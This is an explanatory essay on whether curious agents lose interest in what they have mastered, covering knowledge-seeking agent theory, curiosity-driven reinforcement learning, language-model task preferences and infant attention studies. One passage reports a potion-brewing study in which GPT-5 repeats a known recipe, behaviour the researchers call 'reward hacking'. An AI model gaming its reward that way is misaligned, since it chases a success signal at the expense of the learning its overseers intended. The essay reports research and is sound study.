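The agent has to quadruple the number of flips to gain each additional bit about the coin's bias. It can always learn more about the coin, but it would soon learn faster from almost any other source of information. So interest can fade even when the amount to be learned is unlimited. If the agent knew from the start that the bias was a whole-number percentage, the entropy of the bias would again be finite, at 6.7 bits.

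### Seeking surprise instead

Another kind of knowledge-seeking agent is rewarded by its prediction error in bits, calculated from the average probability that its hypotheses gave to the observation, weighted by how likely it considers each hypothesis. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call this agent "entropy-seeking" and use "information-seeking" for the agent that maximises expected information gain.

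Expected surprise is information gain plus noise, so in a world without chance, an agent that seeks expected surprise (entropy) behaves like one that seeks information gain. But Leike and Hutter point out that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

In a simple example, a screen shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns every second, and a sealed box beside it contains either a red or a blue card, with equal probability. Both agents already know that the screen is random. The entropy-seeking agent values a second at the screen at 10 bits and opening the box at 1 bit, so it watches the screen forever. The information-seeking agent gives the screen no value, so it opens the box, gains 1 bit, and then has no reason to look at either.

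According to Orseau and colleagues, their information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information, and it avoids traps it couldn't escape, since being stuck would stop it from learning about everything else. They also prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. So when its interest runs out, it has learned about more than the actions it usually takes.

### When an agent also wants reward

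An agent that also earns outside reward has to decide when learning is worth the time. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent called BayesExp that normally pursues reward, but seeks information for a while if its expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls towards zero over the agent's lifetime.

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the decision by chance. For every number of steps m, it works out the "expedition" of that length that should teach it the most. The probability that it takes a given step of an expedition is

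ρ = min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η · V )

where V is the information gain that the agent expects from the expedition, and η is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. The other term keeps all the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It caps one-step expeditions at 1/2 and each step of a two-step expedition at 1/12. If the agent doesn't explore, it takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward.

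Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's total probability of exploring goes to zero. If the probability of some expedition kept returning to 10%, say, the agent would complete that expedition again and again and learn something each time, and the gains would add up to more than the limit allows. The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The true environment is on the agent's list. Inq's list contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
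- The starting beliefs have finite entropy. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues give long programs slightly less weight than AIXI does.

The proof that Inq's performance also approaches the best possible requires a third assumption, that the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted as it ages.

The theorem doesn't show how soon the exploring will die down, and the limits in the proof are loose. For a version of Inq with eight equally likely hypotheses and η set to 1, the proof shows only that, on average, there will be at most 2,400 steps on which the probability of starting a one-step expedition is 10% or more. But three questions as good as those about the drawers would be enough to identify the correct hypothesis.

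### Trying everything for ever

A later result by the same three researchers seems to contradict this. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that agents like Inq never stop trying things. The result applies to any asymptotically optimal agent, meaning one whose performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, in every computable environment.

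Suppose an agent gives up on a red button after pressing it 100 times with no effect. In one possible world that has been identical to the real one so far, the 101st press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent won't press the button again, so it will never find out which world it is in. If it is in the one with the reward, it will always fall short of the best possible performance. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable world therefore has to keep pressing the button, and the same applies to anything else it could try. Cohen and colleagues assume that the real world doesn't already offer near-maximum rewards forever, because an agent that had found such rewards could safely stop looking.

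The title refers to the agent eventually trying any option that is fatal, unless it first loses the ability to. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The two results are compatible because the probability of exploring can approach zero so slowly that the agent never stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. On average it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 28 times in the first trillion, and the number grows without limit. If the probability were 1/t², the agent would explore fewer than two times on average in total.

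The red button shows why Inq always has a little left to learn. Each press that does nothing makes it less likely that the next one will do something, but the probability never reaches zero. Inq can return to the button infinitely often and still gain only a finite amount of information, as long as later visits teach it less and less. An agent like this keeps returning to things it has practically mastered, but for an ever smaller share of its time.

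AIXI, which explores only for the sake of reward, may stop exploring completely. In another example from the 2020 paper, a safe action always gives half the maximum reward. A second action either gives nothing until some unknown step and the maximum reward from then on, or never gives any reward. The agent gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.50 to 0.59, so the agent has reason to try it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, there is only about a 1% chance that it will ever give a reward. The agent never tries it again, even though it could still learn whether the action ever gives a reward, because the expected benefit of finding out is smaller than the safe reward it would give up.

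### When the limit doesn't settle the matter

The limit can fail when the agent's list of hypotheses leaves out the true one. Suppose the list has two coins, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that lands heads two thirds of the time, but the real coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second coin, and each tail halves them. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent again considers the two coins equally likely, and the next flip yields 0.08 bits, just as the first flip did. On average this happens about 80 times in the first 10,000 flips. It becomes rarer but never stops, so the agent's actual total gain has no limit.

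A bad list of hypotheses can also end the agent's interest too early. If the real coin lands heads nine times in ten, an agent with the same two hypotheses soon becomes almost certain that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. It then expects to learn nothing more and loses interest, even though it uses an average of 0.68 bits to encode each flip when 0.47 would be enough.

Infinite starting entropy can have a more lasting effect than it did with the coin of unknown bias. Suppose an agent is in an endless corridor of doors, each with a red or a blue card behind it. If it has a separate hypothesis for every possible arrangement of the cards, all equally likely, each new door gives it 1 bit of information, no matter how many it has already opened. But the agent could instead have a single hypothesis, that the card behind each new door is random and stays the same once it has been seen.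 Then its information gain is zero from the start, because opening a door teaches it nothing about how the corridor works, even though it still can't predict the next card. The two cases differ in whether the agent counts the particular cards as part of what it wants to know.

Another problem is that the proof assumes the agent can instantly work out everything its beliefs imply. In one environment that Cohen and colleagues describe in 2020, the agent earns a reward for correctly saying whether the number of the current step is prime or composite. An agent that is certain of this rule has no information left to gain about its environment. But a real computer that knew the rule would still have to find out whether each number was prime, which takes more work as the numbers get longer.

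Ideal knowledge-seeking agents are far from anything a real computer could run. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal one, but only by repeatedly revising its answer. The answer will eventually be close to the right one, but there is no way to know when it is close enough. Inq is not computable at all with its full list of environments, but it could be with a short enough one.

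Chess shows how much the proof leaves out. The rules fit on a page, and someone who has learned them knows exactly how the game works. An ideal agent would immediately see the best move in every position and have nothing left to learn. But human players study the game for decades, because nearly everything they want to know follows from the rules in ways they haven't worked out. Each time they discover a useful pattern, they can predict more with the same amount of thought. This progress is rewarding under Schmidhuber's theory when the theory counts the time a compressor takes as well as the length of the description.

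Some processes may have no shortcuts for predicting them. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. An observer who knew the rule behind such a process would always have more results to calculate, but calculating them wouldn't make the observer any better at predicting the next one. By the standard of compression progress, the process would be as dull as noise once the observer knew its rule, while chess would stay interesting as long as there were shortcuts left to discover.

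## Do trained AI agents lose interest in what they have mastered?

Real computers can't run the ideal agents, but researchers have built curiosity into many working programs and watched them learn. During training, most of these programs turn away from what they have mastered because their designers gave them a reward that shrinks with mastery. Hardly anyone has tested whether a finished model keeps any of this tendency after training ends, which is the question that mostly applies to today's language models.

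### Early experiments with prediction error

The best-known early test is *Curiosity-Driven Exploration by Self-Supervised Prediction* (2017), in which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues rewarded an agent for prediction error while it played *Doom* and *Super Mario Bros*. An agent that had to predict every pixel would find leaves moving in the wind endlessly surprising. To avoid this, the team first trained a network to look at two successive frames and guess which action the agent had taken in between. A network that does this well has to represent whatever the agent's actions affect, and can leave out most other things. The predictor then forecast this network's summary of the next frame, φ, instead of the frame itself. The reward was

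r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ_forecast − φ_actual‖²

which is the squared distance between the forecast summary and the actual one, scaled by a constant η.

With this reward and no game score, the agent learned to get through about 30% of Mario's first level, dodging and killing enemies on the way. When Pathak and colleagues trained it further on a later level, its play got worse. It couldn't get past one difficult spot and could already predict everything before it, so its reward was close to zero and its skills decayed. They compared this to boredom. The agent had mastered only the part of the level it could reach, so its low reward didn't show that it had mastered the whole level.

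A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran similar agents in 54 environments for their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), again without showing them any score. Many of the agents played well anyway. The researchers' explanation was that the agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which was boring to them because they had seen it so often that they could predict it almost perfectly. An observer could easily have mistaken this avoidance for a wish to survive.

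The same study tested the noisy-TV problem by putting a television on a wall in a maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random picture. The agent then took much longer to learn to find its way to the goal. Pathak's filter doesn't help much here, because it removes things that the agent can't affect, and this agent could change the picture.

Burda and three colleagues proposed a way round the problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It works like this:

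1. Create a network with random weights and never train it. It turns each game screen into a list of numbers, which are arbitrary but always the same for the same screen.
2. Train a second network to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent visits.
3. Reward the agent with the second network's error.

The error is small for screens that resemble what the agent has often seen, and large for unfamiliar ones. Since neither network forecasts the future, the randomness of the next event doesn't affect the error. The reward is therefore closer to a measure of novelty based on visit counts than to the prediction error used by the earlier agents. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards, the agent beat the average human score without seeing any human play.

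Once the agent had collected all the rewards it knew how to get, it also kept returning to dangerous objects, which its designers hadn't expected. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, went in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus. The agent can still earn this bonus after it has learned to clear the skull repeatedly, because the bonus depends on how well the second network has learned those screens, and that can lag far behind the agent's skill.

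### Leaving before the job is done

A bonus that fades can also make an agent abandon places it hasn't finished exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues named this problem "detachment" in *Go-Explore* (2019). Suppose an agent starts in a hallway between two wings of a building. It explores ten rooms of the west wing, then wanders into the east wing and spends a long time there. The far end of the west wing still has unexplored rooms, but to reach them the agent would have to cross ten rooms that no longer give it a bonus, so it has no incentive to go back. Training in the east wing may also have overwritten what it knew about getting through the west wing.

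The agent has mastered the ten familiar rooms, so the bonus for each is correct. But it has to pass through them to reach the unexplored rooms, and a reward based only on what is new in each room doesn't reflect that. An agent could still go back if it remembered that the unexplored rooms were there and planned far enough ahead.

Go-Explore solves this by keeping a list of the places the agent has reached and how it got to each one. The agent picks a promising place from the list, returns to it, and only then starts exploring. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored over 43,000 points on average, about four times the previous best. But in the main experiments it returned to places by reloading a saved state of the game, which a robot in a real building can't do.

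### Robots that move on to harder activities

The 2007 paper by Oudeyer's group also describes a physical experiment, in which a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat chose its actions according to its learning progress. The dog could turn its head, bite, and swipe with a paw, and it had one object it could bite and another it could set swinging. At first its actions showed no pattern. Then it went through phases in which it focused on one kind of action, such as biting, without aiming at anything. Later it began to aim its bites at the first object and its swipes at the second. The researchers chose the movements and the toys but didn't program this order.

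Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (2026), in *tinyDSM*, brought the idea to a wheeled robot that weighs 150 grams and runs the whole system in 9 kilobytes of memory. It has five skills to learn: driving straight, turning on the spot, driving a set distance, turning by a set angle, and driving in a square. At each step it practises the skill with the highest motivation, which is

motivation = novelty × progress × difficulty

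Each skill's novelty starts at 50 and falls by 10% each time the robot practises that skill. On each step the robot spends on something else, the skill's novelty recovers by 0.3% of the gap between its current value and 100. Twenty practices in a row lower novelty from 50 to about 6, and the robot then has to spend about 210 steps on other things before novelty returns to 50. Practice therefore reduces the robot's interest in a skill whether or not the robot has learned anything.

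The progress term measures how good the robot already is at a skill, rather than learning progress in the sense used so far. It rises from 20 for a complete beginner to 100 as the skill approaches a threshold of 95% of full marks, then drops steeply above the threshold. The formula as printed would make it negative there, but with the brackets where they probably belong, it drops from 100 to 1, and to 0 for a perfect performance. Difficulty is log₂(2 + s), where s is the robot's combined score on the skills that this one builds on, so it ranges from 1 for the basic movements to about 2.6 for the square.

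In the main run, the robot's motivation for the two basic movements fell while it was still getting better at them, because their novelty fell faster than its skill rose. A robot like this can therefore lose interest before it has mastered anything. Later it spent most of its time driving squares. It couldn't practise the square directly, because that skill is a fixed sequence of the simpler ones, and its squares rarely passed the threshold. Like the noisy television, this difficult task kept attracting the robot even though attempting it taught the robot little.

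About six and a half minutes into another run, the researchers loaded the robot with a 380-gram weight, which made its set distances and angles wrong. Its motivation to practise them, which had faded after it mastered them, rose sharply, and it relearned them within about nine minutes.

In simulations, Kobelrausch and colleagues could adjust how much interest the robot kept in skills it had mastered. When they lowered the threshold for mastery to 90%, the robot hardly ever returned to some of its skills. When they raised the motivation that remains after mastery, it kept revisiting a few skills it already had.

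### Language models that choose what to practise

The same approach now works for agents built on language models. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Its agent learns in Little-Zoo, a text game where it can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and feed plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Of the agent's 25,000 goals, about 20,000 were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore.

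To choose what to practise, the agent needs to know where it is improving, and it can't keep testing itself on 25,000 goals. MAGELLAN therefore trains a second copy of the language model to estimate the agent's chance of success, C, on any goal from its description. The interest in a goal g is the change in that estimate over a recent period:

interest(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

If the agent's success rate on one goal has gone from 30% to 70%, and on another from 95% to 96%, it will practise the first 40 times as often as the second. The estimator treats "grow a lion" and "grow a tiger" as similar, so progress on one also raises the agent's interest in the other. Interest depends on the absolute change in success rate, so getting worse counts as much as getting better, and a goal becomes interesting again if the agent starts to forget it.

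Only MAGELLAN's agent reached 90% success in every category of achievable goal without human experts grouping the goals beforehand. Training lasted 500,000 episodes and was repeated with eight random seeds. An agent that chose goals at random and one that tracked progress on each goal separately did not reach 90% in every category. This is good evidence that dropping mastered goals is an efficient way to train. However, the model had only 248 million parameters, and the researchers built the game to suit the test.

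Gaven and colleagues also looked at what happens when no goal interests the agent. Once it had mastered picking things up and growing plants, and was making no progress on anything else, they replaced all its goals with new ones. With no progress to compare, MAGELLAN guided the agent no better than the simpler methods did, so it had to find something learnable by trying goals at random. It always made at least a fifth of its choices that way. Oudeyer's toy robot also depended on random choices to find what it could still learn.

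Other groups have changed what counts as progress. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) proposes measuring it after the agent has had some time to adapt to a task, because an agent that adapts quickly may still do badly on its first try. According to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), one recent method combines learning progress with a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting. Adding that judgment makes sense because an agent can make steady progress on endless trivial variations. The judgment comes from human writing about what is worth doing, so there is no reason for that part of the agent's interest to fade as the agent learns.

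Learning progress isn't always the most effective intrinsic reward. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldLLM, which keeps a list of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment responds and revises them as it acts. Its designers compared several intrinsic rewards and found that prediction error worked best. Learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

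### Problems that a model always solves

Much of the training of current language models has a similar effect, although nobody designed it to imitate curiosity. In group-relative reinforcement learning, which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model makes several attempts at the same problem and a checker gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

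advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If seven of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.875. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so training mostly discourages whatever went wrong. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the model. Some versions also penalize drifting too far from the original model, but that penalty is unrelated to the problem.

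For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1−p).

| Success rate p | Variance p(1−p) | Chance that all 8 attempts have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a rare failure on a nearly mastered problem still produces a strong correction. These corrections become less frequent as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 99%, only about 8% of groups contain a failure. Problems on which the attempts all succeed or all fail waste computing time, so *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards them and draws new ones until it has a full batch.

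The variance is also related to the speed of learning. Take a simple learner with one adjustable number θ, whose success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), which is also the variance. A training step that changes θ in proportion to that slope raises p by an amount proportional to [p(1−p)]², which is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and 0.0081 at p = 0.9. This learner improves nearly eight times as fast at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.9, and it doesn't improve at p = 1.

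For this reason, some researchers call p(1−p) "learnability" and choose training tasks with a high value of it. But like prediction error, it can stay high on tasks that can't be learned. If the task is to predict a fair coin flip, p stays at 0.5 and p(1−p) stays at its maximum, so a trainer that picked tasks by this measure alone would keep choosing that one.

In self-play systems the model also invents the problems. The one that Zhao, Wu and colleagues present in *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single language model to write short programming puzzles and to solve them, with a computer running the code to check the answers. The model gets a reward for writing a puzzle as well as for solving one:

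reward for the puzzle = 1 − (average success rate), or 0 if that rate is exactly 0 or 1

This reward is highest for puzzles that the solver only just manages, though people often describe it as a reward for intermediate difficulty. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved every time earns nothing. When the model masters a type of puzzle, it has to write harder ones to keep earning rewards. Interest in each puzzle ends, but there can still be interesting puzzles as long as the model can produce new ones.

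### After training stops

In all these systems, a number in the training procedure falls when the agent masters something, but the trained model won't necessarily avoid that thing afterwards. For example, a model will still do a simple sum whenever a user asks, even if training on such sums stopped changing its weights long ago. The lack of further learning doesn't teach it to find sums dull.

Amayuelas and colleagues make much the same distinction. A language model in use is a fixed function that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. The text may grow as the model explores, but the function stays the same. They conclude that today's language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity, since nothing makes them choose actions by how much their predictions would improve. Schmidhuber is one of the team, and their definition of curiosity follows his theory closely, so someone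 who defines curiosity by behaviour could reject the conclusion.

The strongest argument against Amayuelas and colleagues is that language models do learn within a conversation, since their predictions improve as they read more about their situation, even with fixed weights. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the improvement doesn't guide what the agent does next and is lost once the text is gone. For systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, and they propose tests, such as offering an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one.

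Training could still produce a lasting tendency to lose interest in at least two ways. First, a developer could train a model in thousands of different worlds and reward it in each for exploring efficiently. The model might then learn a general habit of investigating what is new and leaving what it has worked out, which it would bring to worlds it had never seen. Second, language models learn from human writing, including writing by people who are bored of something, and may imitate that boredom without the learning that normally comes before it.

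### What language models say and choose

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks. These models are now old. They gave consistent ratings when asked twice, rating coding tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low. The ratings were also somewhat related to behaviour. When a model was offered the same two tasks twice and chose the same one both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average.

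The models also rated their interest in each task and their mastery of it. Across tasks, the two ratings had a correlation of +0.60, so models expressed more interest in what they said they were good at. This doesn't test the learning-progress theories, although it looks like the reverse of what they predict, because it compares different tasks at one time instead of tracking interest in one task as mastery grows. A pianist can love the piano and play it very well, yet be tired of a particular waltz. The list also contained 169 tasks that need a body and 70 that a model ought to refuse, which could easily have lowered both ratings together and so raised the correlation.

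There is good reason to suspect that these answers imitate human ones. The models gave high motivation ratings for volunteering at an animal shelter, which people would expect from a human but not from a language model. The ratings also depended on wording. When Nahum and colleagues told the models in an added sentence that a task was probably too hard and that effort would make no difference, the models rated the task lower and chose it only about one time in eight.

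Newer studies look at choices instead of ratings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offered 20 models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the gap was larger in more capable models. *Social Priors* (2026), which makes models carry out whichever task they choose, describes the preference against tedium as the largest that this kind of research has found so far. Developers have also begun to report task preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which documents the model's testing, reports that the model avoided harmful tasks when given pairs of tasks to choose from.

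These models avoided tedious tasks the first time they encountered them, so their aversion to tedium is different from a loss of interest after mastery. They also wouldn't have learned more from writing a poem than from copying out a list, since neither task would change their weights.

None of this work followed a model's interest in one activity from the first attempt to mastery. Nahum and colleagues took ratings before and after a single attempt, which is too few to show what practice does. After the attempt, they also asked how motivated the model would be to do a similar task. Those answers correlated at 0.71 with the ratings given beforehand, so the models ranked the tasks in roughly the same order both times. But the correlation doesn't show whether motivation fell, because it would be the same if every later rating had been ten points lower.

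The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), reported in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They compared the choices of 175 people and five language models in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions had a fixed secret recipe, and on each of 144 turns players chose which potion to try to make. Nobody told them about the final test on all the recipes.

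People typically worked out one recipe after another and then cycled through the ones they knew, as if rehearsing. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find a recipe that worked and make the same potion again and again. They succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the final test because they had never learned the other recipes. Mastering a potion made these two models more likely to choose it. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the people and got nearly perfect scores on the test. When the researchers had it reason step by step before each choice, it repeated potions even less often than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, rarely found the recipes.

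So there is no general rule that language models drop what they have mastered. But it isn't clear that the experiment measures interest. Players learned each time whether they had succeeded, and a model trained to get things right may repeat a known recipe just to succeed again. Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking". GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning set to a minimum, although asking it to reason made little difference to which potions it chose.

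In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 without a task for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. The weights stayed fixed, but the agents kept written notes and learned a lot. Afterwards, they could get about 10 objects onto the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes.

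These agents rarely repeated an activity exactly and rarely gave one up. One agent started with simple throwing and catching, then added height, timing rules and more objects until it was juggling. Another made a picture out of blocks in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its notes every time for a shape it hadn't done yet. Each version seemed to lose its appeal once the agent had done it, as the theories describe, but the agents may just have been acting out the character description Cloos and colleagues had given them, which included the words "You get bored easily". The researchers also ran five agents without that description to see how much their activities depended on it. They didn't measure whether interest in an activity fell as skill at it rose, either with the description or without it.

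The researchers did notice one kind of fading, though they weren't looking for it. When they let a session run for several hours, the agents became less active and often got stuck doing nothing. Starting a new session every hour helped, even though the agents began each one by reading their notes on the island. If the agents had stopped because they knew the island too well, reading the notes should have made them inactive again. Session length is a likelier cause than mastery, although in the main experiment the hourly restart also returned every block to its original place.

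## Do infants and adults turn away from what they can predict?

In experiments, babies turn away from what they can predict, and adults do so under some conditions. Eight-month-old babies can't have picked up signs of boredom from human writing, as language models may have. It is much harder to show that babies or adults turn away because their predictions have stopped improving, which is the explanation learning-progress theories give. The effects are mostly small, and adults with no goal often keep doing the easiest thing available.

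### Babies who have seen enough

If a baby sees the same picture again and again, each look tends to be shorter than the last. Psychologists call this habituation. Looking time goes back up when a new picture appears, so the baby wasn't just tired. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) describes the usual explanation that infants look at a picture while they are still storing it in memory. In support of this, babies sometimes look longer at a familiar picture for a short while before switching to a new one, apparently because they haven't finished storing the familiar one.

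This early preference for familiar things would be useful evidence that babies are not drawn only to novelty. But *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* did not find it in infants who saw the same stimulus repeatedly. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that a single repeated stimulus may give babies too little to learn.

Apart from the early preference, habituation fits nearly every theory of interest. As an unchanging picture repeats, prediction error, novelty and information gain all fall together, as they do with the recorded song. To separate their effects, researchers have to show babies something that involves chance.

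### Too predictable or too surprising

In the first experiment by Kidd and colleagues, 42 infants aged seven and eight months watched up to 42 animations. Each animation showed a patterned box that opened every two seconds to reveal either a toy or nothing. Each had its own probability of showing the toy, from 0 to 100%. It ended when the baby looked away for one second, or after a minute.

For each opening, the researchers calculated how surprising the result would be to an ideal learner that keeps count of what it has seen:

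probability of an event = (times it has happened + 1) / (events so far + number of possible events)

After four openings that all revealed the toy, this learner assigns probability 5/6 to seeing the toy again and 1/6 to finding the box empty. The toy would carry 0.26 bits of surprise and an empty box 2.6 bits.

Babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits of surprise. The effect was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). An event one standard deviation from the average level of surprise raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched different toys pop up from three boxes. The effect was larger, at 31%, or 43% if the ideal learner used each toy to predict the next.

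The curve in the second experiment was also lopsided. According to the simpler model's coefficients, babies were about 60% more likely to look away when an event was one standard deviation more predictable than average, but only about 5% more likely when it was one standard deviation more surprising. So the evidence that babies look away from what they can predict is stronger than the evidence that they look away from what surprises them.

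The same team tested sounds in *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2014). Thirty-four infants heard sequences made from up to three different sounds, such as a door closing or a train whistle, while the picture on the screen kept repeating. The U-shaped curve appeared again, with an effect of 15%, when the ideal learner used each sound to predict the next. When it only counted sounds, the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for babies' tendency to look away over time. The researchers also discarded 41% of the trials because the babies looked away before the fourth sound. Babies who look away that early have hardly had time to find a sequence predictable or unpredictable, so something else must cause a lot of looking away.

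Theories based on information gain have trouble explaining why babies look away from very surprising events. If the box is empty after the toy has appeared four times in a row, the ideal learner's probabilities shift about 20 times as far as they would if the toy appeared again (0.063 bits against 0.003). A baby who followed the information gain from each event should therefore keep watching. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a rare event may be a sign that the sequence can't be learned, or may take too much effort to store. They also say that the baby's perceptual system might filter out input that looks unreliable, with no strategy for learning involved. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) provides some evidence against the effort explanation, because it found that expecting to spend more effort on getting an answer didn't reduce adults' curiosity about it.

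A U-shaped curve also doesn't show whether interest ends with mastery. If the toy appears at random half the time, each opening still carries about 1 bit of surprise, close to the babies' preferred level, long after a baby has learned the odds. As with the bent coin, only a baby who followed learning progress would then lose interest. Kidd and colleagues also measured the ideal learner's remaining uncertainty about the odds, and it didn't significantly predict when babies looked away. This is only weak evidence against the progress theory, because that uncertainty shrinks as a sequence goes on, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of time.

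If the preferred level of complexity depends on learning, it should rise as the learner improves. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) reports such a shift. Babies' preferences also seem to change with age. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) cites several earlier studies which found that older infants prefer more complex displays than younger ones do. In its own experiment, older infants looked longer at photographs with more edges, while younger infants and toddlers did not. But older infants have better eyesight as well as more knowledge, and the younger ones may not have been able to see some of the edges.

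### Staying while there is something to gain

In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) tested information gain directly. Eight-month-olds watched a shape that appeared in the centre of a screen, vanished, and reappeared in one of the four quarters. Depending on the sequence, it reappeared in the same quarter 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Each sequence had up to 15 rounds and stopped if the baby looked away for more than a second.

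An ideal learner first gives each quarter a probability of 25%. If the shape first reappears at the top left, that quarter's probability rises to 40% and the others fall to 20%. The information gain is the size of this shift, about 0.08 bits. If the shape keeps coming back to the top left, the second appearance gives 0.03 bits and the eighth only 0.002. But if the eighth appearance is somewhere else, it gives 0.04 bits. Surprise and information gain therefore tend to rise together, so the researchers had to separate their effects statistically.

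Information gain predicted the babies' looking better than the other measures compared, including surprise and the overall predictability of the sequence. Infants looked longer at events from which they could learn more, and tended to look away when they could learn nothing more from a sequence. This is the most direct evidence from infants for the idea that interest ends when learning stops.

A later analysis, *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025), supports part of it. It added 40 babies to the original group, and 70 of the 90 provided usable data. Looking time again rose with information gain, by about 66 milliseconds per unit (apparently a standard deviation) for a shape visible for 1.5 seconds. Surprise had no significant effect. This time, however, babies also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable,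 by a similar amount, even after the analysis controlled for information gain. That could be because unpredictability attracts babies, or because the ideal-learner model doesn't quite match how they learn.

The babies moved their eyes to the shape about 180 milliseconds faster when it appeared in its usual place, so they had learned something. This check is valuable because an ideal learner's calculations show only what a baby could have learned.

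It is less clear that the babies' looking measures interest. A baby may look longer at an informative event because the event takes longer to process, whether or not the baby wants to see more. The decision to look away is probably better evidence of interest, though a baby can also look away because of a noise or to check on a parent. The 2025 analysis used the length of looks, not the decision to look away, so it doesn't directly confirm the 2020 finding that babies look away when there is nothing more to learn.

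Habituation may mostly measure how quickly babies take in a picture. De Boer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the same group in which babies who habituated faster also processed information faster, but their looking didn't follow information gain any more closely. If habituation does mostly measure processing speed, decades of habituation experiments support the learning-progress theories less than they seem to.

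There is some evidence that following information gain is a lasting trait. De Boer and colleagues gave 60 of the children an intelligence test at three and a half, and sensitivity to information gain at eight months accounted for 22% of the variation in their scores. But that figure comes from fitting a flexible curve to the data, and the straight-line analysis that the researchers had registered in advance showed no link. The link held only among the 20 most sensitive children.

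Infants may also turn away before they have finished learning a particular sequence. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* used sequences in which the first few rounds were the most informative. Over several sequences, the infants learned to give less weight to the later rounds. They resemble the agent that learned to expect patterns in red boxes, but they learned when to stop expecting anything new.

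### Half-known answers

Adults can tell researchers how curious they are. In the 1990s the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. In his theory, as *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026) summarises it, a little knowledge makes people more curious because it raises new questions, and further knowledge gradually satisfies their curiosity.

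Min Jeong Kang and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by asking people trivia questions. Participants guessed each answer, rated how confident and how curious they were, and then saw the correct answer. They were most curious when they were moderately confident, and less curious when they felt sure of the answer or had no idea.

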